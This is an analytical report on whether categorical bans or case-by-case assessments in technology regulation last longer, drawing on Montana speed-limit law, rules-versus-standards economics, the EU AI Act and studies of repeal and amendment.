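# Categorical rules and performance arguments in technology regulation: which last, and why

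## Two kinds of rule, and what it means for a rule to last

Laws that regulate technology mostly take one of two forms. A categorical rule, which lawyers also call a bright-line rule, applies to everything in a defined class, regardless of the merits of the individual case. A ban on blinding laser weapons, for example, covers carefully designed weapons as well as crude ones. A case-by-case assessment makes the outcome depend on evidence about the particular product, system or use. Legislators use both forms, sometimes together, to regulate chemicals, cameras, weapons and software. The choice affects who has to prove what, and it may also affect how long a law survives lawsuits, lobbying and changes of government.

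### One road, two rules

Speed limits are the usual example, and Montana has tried both kinds of rule. Under a fixed limit of 75 miles per hour, a driver going 80 has broken the law, even in a good car on an empty road. If the law instead requires a reasonable speed, a police officer and then a court have to consider the traffic, the road and the car to decide whether 80 was too fast.

After Congress repealed the federal speed limits in the mid-1990s, Montana relied on the duty. It became the last state without a posted daytime limit, according to CBS News' *Montana OKs A Speed Limit*. Its "basic rule" required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

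In March 1996 a Montana highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, in daylight, on a dry road with almost no traffic, and gave him a ticket. Two juries convicted him. His appeal to the Montana Supreme Court, *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), depended on what speed would have been legal, and nobody on the state's side could say. The patrolman thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The court asked the state's Attorney General how fast a person could safely assume it was legal to drive in a new car, on a clear day, in light traffic. "There is no numerical limit that I can cite you," he replied. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgment.

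The judges held the speed clause void for vagueness. Under that doctrine, a criminal law fails if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves the police free to enforce it as they please. The ruling concerned punishment for speed alone, and the judges pointed out that the state could still prosecute reckless and careless driving, offences that also depend on the circumstances. By Memorial Day 1999, Montana had a limit of 75 on its interstate highways, two years after its legislature had rejected a speed limit bill.

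This is weaker evidence for fixed numbers than it first appears, because the federal limits that Congress had repealed a few years earlier were also fixed numbers, and it took only a vote to remove them. Montana also now has both kinds of rule in one section of its code. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets a cap of 80 mph on most interstates, lets drivers exceed the limit by 10 mph when they overtake in a passing zone on a two-lane road, and, below the cap, still requires a speed that is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions".

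### Form, argument and object

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how to distinguish rules from standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers fill in the content of a rule before people act, while a court fills in the content of a standard afterwards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a spill, which ones count. Kaplow treats the difference as one of degree. If everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard works almost like the list. He also warns against confusing timing with detail. Lawmakers write tax codes in advance and in great detail, while a court deciding an open question may consider only a few of the relevant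 facts.

Kaplow's distinction overlaps heavily, but not perfectly, with the one between categorical rules and case-by-case assessment. For example, a regulator who licenses medicines assesses each drug on its own evidence, but does so before anyone sells it. Such licensing usually involves risk-benefit balancing, in which the regulator weighs expected harm against expected gain. Another common form of case-by-case assessment is the duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm, whose content regulators or courts settle later.

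Legislators often make such duties more specific by adding lists of steps. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, describes a 2024 Connecticut bill that would have required companies using high-risk AI systems to protect consumers from "reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that had completed certain steps, such as impact assessments and notices to consumers, would have started with a presumption in its favour.

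The form of a rule is separate from the argument used to win it. The two are easiest to confuse with performance arguments, which are arguments for or against restricting a technology based on its current performance, such as its error rate. These arguments often lead to case-by-case assessment, since error rates differ from one product to the next, but they can also help to produce categorical bans. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, in workplaces and schools. *Recital 44*, in the Act's preamble, cites as reasons the systems' "limited reliability" and the great variation in how people express emotion, across cultures and even within one person.

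The same passage also makes a different argument, about the imbalance of power between employer and worker or school and pupil. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* treats that imbalance as the main reason for the ban. Campaigners tend to use both arguments. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, from the American privacy group EPIC, attacks the science behind emotion recognition and also calls its use a violation of fundamental rights. If engineers built a reliable emotion reader, the scientific argument would weaken, but the argument about power might get stronger. Hartzog and colleagues, who also want emotion recognition banned, write that accurate AI systems are "if anything, more dangerous", because powerful people will find more uses for them.

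The form of the ban determines who can act on new evidence. An employer cannot escape the ban by showing that a particular product works well, because the ban does not depend on accuracy. The employer would have to persuade legislators to change the law. Under a case-by-case assessment, the employer could present the same evidence to a regulator or a judge, one product at a time.

A rule with exceptions is still categorical if the exceptions are themselves classes. The emotion ban exempts systems for medical or safety reasons, and Montana exempts overtaking. Somebody still has to decide which cases belong to each class, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects trouble with the emotion ban, which covers detecting emotion but not fatigue, although a tired face and a sad one can look alike. An exception that depends on whether somebody behaved reasonably, however, brings back case-by-case assessment.

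The AI Act gained a provision of that kind in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on marketing is categorical for systems whose makers intend that output. For other systems, it applies where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on the specific system and the state of the art. This second part works more like a duty of care, although lawmakers put the whole provision in the list of prohibitions.

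The object of a rule is the thing it governs. The object of that ban is the sale and use of certain systems, and its preamble leaves developers free to build the underlying capability to generate or manipulate images. Other rules govern data, people of a certain age, weapons, or what a system can do. A rule's object can affect how long the rule lasts. Blinding lasers have few buyers and face scanners have many, so if the ban on lasers holds and a duty on face scanners collapses, the form of the two rules may have had little to do with it. Researchers use the term "selection effect" for a false pattern that arises because the cases were not chosen alike.

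### Performance-based regulation

Performance-based regulation is different from a performance argument, despite the similar name. In performance-based regulation, the regulator sets a required result and lets each firm decide how to reach it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) reports that participants at a 2002 workshop broadly agreed on that definition. The idea is very old. The Code of Hammurabi required a shipbuilder to make the ship tight but didn't specify how. The opposite is a design standard, which specifies what equipment or method firms must use.

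A performance-based rule can also be a bright line. Coglianese and Nash give two ways to regulate the plants beside a railway. The regulator can require the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules set a result and leave the means open, but the first calls for judgment about each stretch of line, while the second is as categorical as a speed limit.

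A performance argument is about whether to restrict a technology at all, while performance-based regulation sets what a firm must achieve once a regulator has decided to act. Someone can use a performance argument to win a flat ban, and a regulator can write a performance standard for a technology that everyone agrees works well.

In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Cary Coglianese doubts that performance standards provoke fewer disputes, though their supporters sometimes expect them to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued many emissions limits of this type, and both businesses and environmental groups have continued to sue over them.

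### Five fates

A rule survives if it escapes five fates. Each can happen to a rule of either form.

- Annulment: a court strikes the rule down, in whole or in part, as happened to Montana's basic rule.

- Repeal: the body that made the rule, or a successor, withdraws it. The federal speed limits went this way.

- Postponement: the rule stays on the books but its start date moves. The EU's 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected.

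- Narrowing: the rule stands but its scope or its penalties shrink. The same amendment redefined "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI systems count as high-risk, so as to leave out systems meant only for convenience or efficiency. Raising Montana's interstate limit from 75 to 80 counts too, since it made fewer speeds illegal.

- Non-enforcement: the authorities leave the rule in place and do not apply it. This is the hardest to detect, because the text never changes.

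Some cases fall between these. Volkswagen evaded the EPA's limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, according to Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review. The agency had not abandoned the limits, but they had no practical effect on those cars. Enforcement also varies in degree. When Montana's fixed speed limit took effect, the head of its highway patrol promised to be neither lax nor especially strict.

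Annulments and repeals are easy to count, but counting only these makes rules look more durable than they are. A law that has lost half its scope, or that has been delayed twice and still hasn't taken effect, remains on the statute book. Age also matters, because a ban that took effect last year has had little time to be tested.

A rule can last without being good. US regulators once required medicine bottles to resist children and tested them only for that. The caps were also hard for adults to open, so many adults left them off, which raised the risk of poisoning the children the rule was meant to protect. Regulators took years to add a test for adults, and throughout that time the flawed standard did well by the measure of the five fates.

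Categorical rules always have a version of this problem. A speed limit of 75 is over-inclusive because it catches harmless cases, such as a careful driver on an empty highway, and under-inclusive because it misses harmful ones, such as a driver doing 74 in fog. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) bases its economic analysis partly on these errors. A rule can produce them for decades without meeting any of the five fates, and sometimes repeal is the better outcome.

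### The claim and the reason to doubt it

This report tests the claim that categorical rules survive lawsuits, lobbying and political change better than case-by-case assessments do. The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the claim some support. It delayed the high-risk duties, many of which require evidence about the particular system, but did not suspend or defer the Act's prohibitions (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). This support is weaker than it looks, because legislators find it easier to delay rules that have not started. The prohibitions already applied, while the high-risk duties had not started and were waiting for technical standards.

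The strongest reason for doubt comes from people who favour bans. Hartzog and colleagues call for bright-line prohibitions on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and more, yet they also write that duties of care have proven "resilient and flexible in response to technological change" over decades. They offer no count to support this, but it is a notable concession. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific rules for the most capable AI systems "can quickly become outdated", and they advise regulators to begin with high-level principles and add rules as they learn more. Their concern is whether a rule fits the technology, but a rule that no longer fits also gives its opponents a reason to reopen it. A duty to take reasonable care may last longer because it contains no number that can become outdated. Courts and regulators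 can change what the duty demands while its wording stays the same for decades, and a count of surviving statutes would not record that change.

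## Why the form of a rule might affect its survival

Economists and lawyers who compare rules with standards have mostly asked which works better, not which lasts longer. Their models still bear on survival, because people have a reason to get rid of a rule that costs too much to maintain or that a large company can bend.

### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

Kaplow's 1992 model compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs lawmakers more to write because they settle the details in advance. A standard costs less to write, but people who want to comply spend more to find out what it requires, and courts spend more to decide cases. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often people will need to know what the law requires.

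Suppose a government wants to keep dangerous solvents out of rivers. Drawing up a list of banned solvents costs $2 million in research and hearings, while drafting a general duty not to release anything dangerous costs $200,000. For each decision, a factory spends $100 to check the list. Under the general duty it spends $1,000, mostly on lawyers and chemists. The list costs $1.8 million more to write and saves $900 per decision, so it pays for itself after 2,000 decisions. If factories face 10,000 decisions, the list saves a net $7.2 million, but if they face only 500, it loses $1.35 million.

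Kaplow's example compares costs, but it also has implications for how long a rule lasts. The government can't recover the $2 million it spent on the list, and replacing the list with the general duty would cost another $200,000 and raise everybody's cost per decision, so the savings argument favours keeping the list. Rapid technical change weakens that argument. If chemists invent solvents so fast that the government has to rewrite the list every four years, at $1.8 million a time, the list needs to settle 500 decisions a year to be worth having, and a small industry won't produce that many.

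Cost also affects whether people check what the law requires. A small firm will probably look up a solvent on a list, but it may guess if finding out requires a $1,000 opinion. Kaplow concludes that people are more likely to comply with a rule that lawmakers wrote in advance than with a standard whose content is decided after they act. A rule that people follow unprompted needs fewer inspectors, which helps protect it against non-enforcement.

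### Who moves first

Firms usually know their own compliance costs, which regulators have to guess. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model this problem in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, using the example of a regulator who wants banks to hold more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Each bank's compliance costs are either low or high, and only the bank knows which, but the regulator has to set one requirement for all banks. Under a rule, the regulator announces the requirement before the banks act. Under a standard, the regulator tells banks to take due care, watches how much capital they choose, and then sets the level that everyone must meet. A bank that has to change its capital level to comply pays an adjustment cost.

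In one of the paper's numerical examples, put in dollars, the public gains $50 million from each bank that holds high capital. Holding it costs a low-cost bank $10 million and a high-cost bank $100 million, and changing course later costs either of them $5 million. The regulator has no idea what share of banks are low-cost. A rule requiring high capital would cost $55 million per bank on average, more than the benefit, so the best rule requires nothing and gains nothing. Under a standard, with many small banks, the low-cost banks raise their capital and the others do not, so the regulator can see the mix from their choices. The regulator then demands high capital if more than 55 percent of banks have already chosen it. The gain averages $7.6 million per bank after subtracting the cost of wrong guesses.

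The result reverses when there is one big bank and changing course is expensive. Suppose the benefit and compliance costs stay the same, but there is a 90 percent chance that the bank is low-cost, and changing course costs $45 million. A rule requiring high capital would gain $31 million on average. Under a standard, the bank holds little capital and waits. Forcing it to change would now cost at least $55 million for a benefit of $50 million, so the regulator leaves it alone, as the bank expected. Kotowski and colleagues call rules "immune" to this kind of posturing, because the requirement exists before the bank can act. A technology company is in much the same position as the bank if millions of people have its product before anyone has decided what "reasonable" means.

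In the model, a rule does strictly better with a single large firm only where adjustment is expensive and the firm probably has low costs. With many small firms, the standard performs better relative to the rule as uncertainty grows, and uncertainty is normal for a new technology. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest a hybrid, in which a rule excludes the worst options at the start and a standard is later used to choose among the rest.

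The model assumes that a rule survives, so it cannot explain why one would. It also assumes perfect enforcement, error-free courts and a regulator who knows the size of the public benefit. Nobody in the model lobbies to change a rule, sues over it or repeals it. A footnote adds the assumption that the regulator will enforce an announced rule even against a high-cost bank that has ignored it, since agencies may face consequences for backing down. Without that assumption, the big bank could treat the rule as it treated the standard, by holding little capital until the deadline and then pointing to the $55 million. The EU's lawmakers accepted an argument of that kind, among others, when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

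### How a performance argument expires

A restriction can lose its justification even if its form is sound. When a technology improves steadily, anyone can calculate how long a performance argument will last.

Suppose a legislature bans a screening tool because it gets 8 percent of people wrong, and most legislators would accept 1 percent. Face recognition, which has become much more accurate, is the obvious real example. If engineers halve the error rate every two years, it reaches 1 percent after three halvings, or six years. From then on, the argument from error rates helps the ban's opponents. In general, that argument supports the ban for h × log₂(e ÷ t) years, where e is the initial error rate, t is the rate people will tolerate, and h is the number of years the error rate takes to halve.

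| Error rate at the start | Tolerated error rate | Years to halve errors | Years until the defence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 2 | 6 |
| 16% | 1% | 2 | 8 |
| 8% | 0.5% | 2 | 8 |
| 8% | 1% | 1 | 3 |
| 8% | 1% | 4 | 12 |

If the tool starts out twice as bad, or the defenders insist on twice the accuracy, they gain only the time it takes to halve the error rate once more. The pace of engineering matters more, and the defenders don't control it.

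They can dispute the inputs, though. The error rate may stop falling before it reaches the tolerated level, or people may become less tolerant as they get used to better machines. If the tolerated rate also halves every two years, the defence never fails. Averages can also hide differences between groups. A group for whom the tool errs four times as often reaches 1 percent four years after everyone else. Use also tends to grow. One million screenings a year at 8 percent produce 80,000 mistakes, and so do eight million at 1 percent, so a campaigner who counts mistakes instead of percentages would have as strong a case after those six years as before.

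After the sixth year, the outcome depends on the form of the restriction. Under a case-by-case assessment, the tool now passes, and the law stays in force without restricting it. A ban can stay in force for years after the reason given for it stops being true, which makes it awkward for its supporters to defend in court.

A reason unrelated to errors does not weaken as the tool becomes more accurate. If the legislature banned the tool because employers should not have that kind of power over their staff, halving the error rate e does not affect the argument. If accurate tools are more dangerous, as Hartzog and colleagues argue, greater accuracy strengthens the case for the ban.

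Nuclear weapons are an example from outside domestic law. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) discussed the argument that a nuclear weapon small enough for ground troops to use, if delivered accurately, was just another form of artillery. He accepted that the technical differences had largely gone but thought the distinction still mattered, because a shared expectation that nuclear weapons were different limited their use. Improvements in accuracy could not refute that expectation. Schelling suggested, however, that a government could deliberately erode it, for instance by using nuclear explosives widely in earth-moving projects, or strengthen it by negotiating a ban on tests.

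### Lines that are easy to hold

Schelling begins his explanation of why some limits hold with poison gas, which the main European powers did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. Their restraint was largely tacit. He lists compromises they might have reached instead, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for defending forces, or no gas without warning. Each side would have had to guess which of these the other had in mind, a problem that "no gas" avoided. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that people converge on without discussion because it stands out from the alternatives.

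Schelling proposed a test in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if all their answers match. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit, such as no use at all, would match others, while those who specified a size of weapon or a type of target would find few matches or none.

Schelling also thought that the strength of a limit depends partly on whether there is another obvious stopping place beyond it. An army that crosses a national border has no obvious next place to stop, so the other side has reason to resist at the border even if the land just beyond it is worth little. Similarly, a coalition defending a total ban would have a clear position, while one defending a partial limit would have to agree on how much to allow, and do so again whenever an industry asked for a little more. The analogy is loose, because warring states have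 no court above them and often can't talk to each other, whereas legislators negotiate routinely. Schelling argued that obvious stopping places, or focal points, still matter when people can negotiate openly, though less.

His theory also covers only categorical rules that differ from the alternatives in kind. A speed limit of 75 differs from one of 80 only in degree, and Montana's move from 75 to 80 is the sort of drift he would have expected. Numerical thresholds for AI, such as those based on the computing power used in training, look vulnerable for the same reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats useful thresholds as compromises between what matters and what regulators can measure.

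Breaches of a simple prohibition are also easy to see, which makes it harder for officials to let the rule lapse quietly. Anyone can photograph a banned product on a shop shelf, but to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, an investigator needs its internal documents and someone has to judge what they reveal. But visibility depends on what the rule regulates as well as its form. Volkswagen's cars exceeded a fixed limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years, and the breach wasn't visible to people looking at the cars.

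A rule with no halfway point can collapse all at once. Schelling thought that the main inhibition against nuclear weapons might disappear the first time someone used one in a limited war, because neither side could count on it in the next war. If he was right about limits of this kind, flat bans should suffer fewer small losses than flexible duties but run a greater risk of sudden collapse. Researchers who compared the two over a quiet decade would see only the small losses and overestimate how durable bans are.

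### Who has to prove what

Evidence about a new technology is usually scarce, and when it is, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. Under a ban, whoever wants to lift the ban bears that burden. Under case-by-case assessment, who bears it depends on the law. A licensing agency can require a company to prove that its product is safe, while in a negligence suit the injured person has to prove the harm.

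Case-by-case assessment also gives a company more attempts to win a concession. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten applications give the company a 65 percent chance of winning at least one. A ban might come up for a vote once or twice in the same period. However, a successful repeal campaign frees a whole class of products, not just the one covered by an application.

Officials who decide cases may resist pressure better than this suggests. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) discusses the incentives at the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines. The public blames the agency if it approves a drug that later proves harmful, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who suffer when it delays a good one. Dickinson considers this a defect because it makes regulators too cautious. It probably helps a licensing system survive, though, because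 officials who fear visible mistakes don't give way easily to promising figures. Some of the durability that people credit to bright-line rules may come from putting the burden of proof on the company, which lawmakers can do without banning anything.

### Categories that age

The mechanisms that favour categorical rules work best while the class of products a statute covers still matches the problem lawmakers had in mind. As new products appear, a rule written for one generation of machines catches harmless uses of the next and misses new ways of doing harm. People restricted for no good reason then have grounds to complain, and people still being harmed have little reason to defend the rule.

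In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) saw dilemmas both in having rules and in doing without them, and proposed ways around them. One is to prefer rules that allocate entitlements and leave the outcome to private choice. For example, a law could give employees a right to refuse camera monitoring and let them bargain over that right, instead of banning the cameras. Another is to give officials and citizens a legitimate way to soften rigid rules. Among the five fates, much of that softening would count as narrowing, even where it saved the rule from repeal, though someone who shares Sunstein's view would call it maintenance.

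The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Dickinson uses as a case study, shows how far a category can drift. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with hackers in mind, when few people used computers and the sensitive ones belonged to governments and banks. The Act made it a crime to access certain computers without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which came to mean practically anything with an internet connection. Soon most office workers had such a computer on their desks and an employer's policy about how to use it, so prosecutors and companies could argue that an employee who checked personal email at work had broken a federal anti-hacking law.

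Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who misuse information they are allowed to access. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that it covers people who obtain information they have no right to obtain, but not those who misuse information open to them. The case involved a police officer who had permission to search a licence-plate database and searched it for private reasons. The majority feared that the government's broader reading would make it a crime to use a false name on Facebook.

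Dickinson presents the Act as a warning, and it does show that a rule can come to fit its circumstances badly. But it also shows that such a rule can last. Although the world around the Act changed greatly, Congress expanded it, no court struck it down, and 35 years passed before the Supreme Court narrowed it. Part of the trouble also came from vague wording, because the Act never clearly explained what it meant to exceed authorized access. A more precise category might have aged better.

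Outdated rules can persist simply because they are hard to change. Administrative lawyers use the term "ossification" to describe how US agencies came to face so many required analyses, reviews and likely lawsuits that they avoid writing or updating rules. According to Dickinson, agencies rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. If survival is measured by counting repeals, an ossified rule appears durable even though officials may be working around its text.

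Advice on AI reflects the same worry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends that the UK set broad principles for developers of the most advanced models and let a regulator adapt the details, so that the requirements don't become too rigid.

Case-by-case systems can also fit badly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act's processes and technical standards as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. For example, a developer has to document known risks of bias in its training data, but probably can't predict how a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London will create different risks with the same model. EU law may also apply separately to an AI system and to the platform that hosts it, and so miss harms that arise from the combination. Prescribed processes and bright-line rules both go out of date because they contain detail written in advance.

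### Laws that name no technology

If detail makes laws go out of date, the least detailed laws are the most likely to last. Dickinson defends the general law of property, contract, negligence and fraud as the best way to govern new technology. These doctrines concern relationships between people, so a new device doesn't make them obsolete. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can sue for defamation without waiting for a chatbot statute. Dickinson would leave judges to refine the general law case by case, and would let innovators proceed until someone shows they have caused harm.

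He makes a political argument as well as a legal one. A statute about one technology matters a great deal to a few large companies and only slightly to everyone else, so those companies put more effort into shaping it. Negligence law binds hospitals, hauliers and software firms alike, which makes it a poor target for any one industry. This is a reason to expect it to outlast both bans and licensing schemes for particular products.

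General wording has not always been enough to make a rule last. Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 without tying it to particular machines, but home video recorders and then streaming still led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen, a failure Dickinson himself cites. A statute can avoid naming any device and still depend on assumptions about how people copy things. Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed clause was very general, and a court struck it down because the state was using it to punish people, and judges demand more precision from criminal law. A general duty is therefore safer when the consequence is compensation.

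Leaving the detail to judges has its own risks. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that a concrete dispute may distort a judge's view more than inform it, because the case may be unlike most of those the ruling will govern. The danger seems greater with a new technology, since the first lawsuit may involve an unusual user or an early product that soon disappears.

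Waiting for proof of harm also lets companies move first. In the model of Kotowski and colleagues, the big bank escapes because, by the time the regulator acts, changing course costs more than it is worth. Dickinson would reply that regulators who act early are guessing, and that a wrong guess can stop useful products that nobody will ever know about. How much weight each side deserves depends on how hard the technology is to withdraw. A court can order a company to change a misleading contract fairly cheaply, but it is harder to reverse the spread of a product that other businesses have built on.

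Courts can change what a general duty requires, so its survival may be of little use to someone who wants emotion-reading cameras kept out of classrooms. If a court decided that a school had acted reasonably in installing them, the cameras would stay even though the law of negligence had survived.

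## What experiments and counts of laws and lawsuits show

If the form of a rule affects how long it lasts, the effect should show up in how people respond to each form, how soon legislatures change it and how often judges strike it down. Researchers have studied all three, but few recorded which form the rules took. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it counts against the claim.

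### Instructions and protected values

Kaplow expected people to comply more readily with law whose content they can look up in advance. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) tested a related idea in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* by asking people to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether the instructions appealed to good faith, and whether participants worked under a review. This 2x2x2 design produced eight groups, which let the researchers separate the effect of each choice from the effects of combinations. Because participants could make many kinds of edits, the researchers could also measure whether people followed the instructions separately from how well they did the job.

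Boussalis and colleagues expected detailed instructions to raise compliance but damage performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to strengthen people's commitment when combined with an appeal to good faith. They found that people who needed guidance, as editors do, performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones.

That gives some support to rules written in advance, but the participants had nothing to gain from editing badly. A factory that saves money by dumping solvent may know exactly what the law requires. Detail is also different from categorical form. A ban on blinding lasers fits in one sentence, while the instructions for a case-by-case licence application can run to hundreds of pages.

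Other experiments, on values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money, help to explain why some bans seem closed to negotiation. Someone might reject the destruction of a species, for instance, whatever the economic gain. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed that such refusals come from rules about what a person may take part in, rather than from adding up consequences. People who refused a trade-off also tended to treat the amount of damage as irrelevant and to get angry at the idea of trading, so a performance argument has little effect on someone who thinks like this.

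Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and spending the money on other hospital needs. People thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, people thought better of an administrator who took a long time. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

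This suggests that a regulator who carefully weighs children's safety against a company's revenue may look worse than a legislator who refuses to make the comparison, even if both forbid the product. If voters react as Tetlock's participants did, politicians will find a ban that protects something sacred easier to defend than a case-by-case assessment that usually reaches the same result.

However, protected values give way more easily than people's first answers suggest. Tetlock reported in 2003 that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as tragic or routine. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people softened some of their refusals when asked to think of counterexamples. An industry that wants a ban lifted can use the same methods. It will do better by setting privacy against the safety of missing children than against its own profits.

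Laboratory findings are weak evidence of how long laws last. Participants respond within minutes to a single description, without the repeated lobbying, lawsuits and elections that laws face. Whether people refuse to bargain also depends on the subject, not the form of the rule, so the same person may refuse all bargaining over human organs but bargain readily over speed limits. At most, these experiments support the prediction that bans will last where many people already hold the value behind them.

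### How soon legislatures change their minds

No government publication lists the laws that the US Congress has repealed. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead therefore compiled their own list of major repeals between 1877 and 2012, using old newspapers and reference books. Ragusa describes the results in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*

They used survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The method accounts for patients who are still alive when the study ends and for those who entered it later than others. Studies of laws need the same adjustments. Suppose a country passed ten bans in 1980 and ten duties of care in 2010, and by 2020 had repealed five of the bans and two of the duties. The share repealed is 50 percent for the bans and 20 percent for the duties, but the bans were passed 30 years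 earlier. If the repealed bans lasted 20 years on average and the repealed duties five, the bans were in force for a total of 300 years and the duties for 90. That is 1.7 repeals per hundred years in force for the bans and 2.2 for the duties, so the bans had a slightly lower repeal rate.

Survival analysis uses this kind of rate, which statisticians call the hazard. The hazard is the chance that a law falls in a given period if it has lasted until then. Researchers can study which circumstances raise or lower it.

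Ragusa and Birkhead found that party circumstances mattered most. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took both houses in 1995 after decades as the weaker party, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity raised the predicted probability of repeal by 208 percent. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had held both houses throughout the previous decade. Congress was also more likely to repeal tax laws, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

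Ragusa's factors don't include the form of the rule, and the examples on the list don't settle whether form matters. Two categorical rules lasted more than 60 years before Congress repealed them: the Chinese Exclusion Acts (1882 to 1943), which barred a whole class of people from entering the country, and the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking (1933 to 1999). Congress repealed the federal speed limits in 1995, the first year of the new Republican majority, when the party model would have predicted a higher risk of repeal whether the limits were written as numbers or as a duty.

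Amendments are far more common than repeals, so researchers have more of them to count. In *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, Brenner and Fazekas (2021) followed more than 2,500 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. They examined whether laws went longer without amendment if the government had published an impact assessment, a study of a law's expected effects, before they passed.

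In any given month, a law with an impact assessment was 32 to 42 percent less likely to be amended for the first time than a comparable law without one. The estimate varied with which other factors the model included, such as the governing party's share of seats and the state of the economy. The link also held for repeated amendments. The predicted effect was largest when political power changed hands, which is when a law most needs protection.

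That is evidence against one version of the claim. If relying on evidence made a law fragile, because opponents could always come back with new figures, laws with impact assessments should have changed sooner. Brenner and Fazekas suggest that an assessment might protect a law by improving it, or merely by signaling that experts and not partisans shaped it, which would make later changes look worse.

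The evidence is limited because an impact assessment is a study of a proposal, not a form of rule. A government can assess a flat ban and pass a duty of care without any assessment. Governments also chose which laws to assess, and they may have picked the ones they had prepared most carefully, which might have lasted anyway. The rate of assessment ranged from 2.5 percent of observations in Hungary to 48.1 percent in the UK, and the study counts a thin assessment the same as a thorough one.

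The outcome is also only a rough match for the five fates, because Brenner and Fazekas counted every modification, whether parliament strengthened the law or gutted it. Their variables include the law's length, its time in parliament and the government's ideology, but not whether the law was a categorical rule. The closest of these to a measure of form is length. Each additional thousand words raised the hazard of amendment by about 0.8 percent, or about 8 percent for 10,000 words, which is consistent with the concern that detailed laws become outdated.

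The risk that a European law would be amended for the first time was highest in its first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. Supporters who cite a new ban's first two years as proof of its strength are therefore looking at the right period, provided the ban was already in force.

### Judges and the analysis behind a rule

In the United States, federal agencies write most of the detailed rules on technology, and anyone harmed by one can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules, and opponents can attack that comparison.

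These cases test a rule's justification more than its form. An agency can use benefit-cost analysis to justify a flat ban, as the EPA did in the asbestos rule that a court struck down in 1991. Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, count that ruling among the two most vilified in administrative law. Still, the cases show what can happen to a rule that depends on a calculation.

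Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied 38 federal appeals court decisions. They searched a legal database for opinions that mentioned benefit-cost analysis, then removed older cases and those a higher court had later overturned. The courts upheld the agency's analysis in full in almost 60 percent of the decisions and criticised some part of it, sometimes aggressively, in about 40 percent. The courts usually objected that the agency had left out a whole category of costs or benefits. The 40 percent figure overstates the risk that a court will annul a rule, because courts can criticise an analysis without annulling the rule. It may also understate that risk, because agencies may never have issued rules they expected courts to annul.

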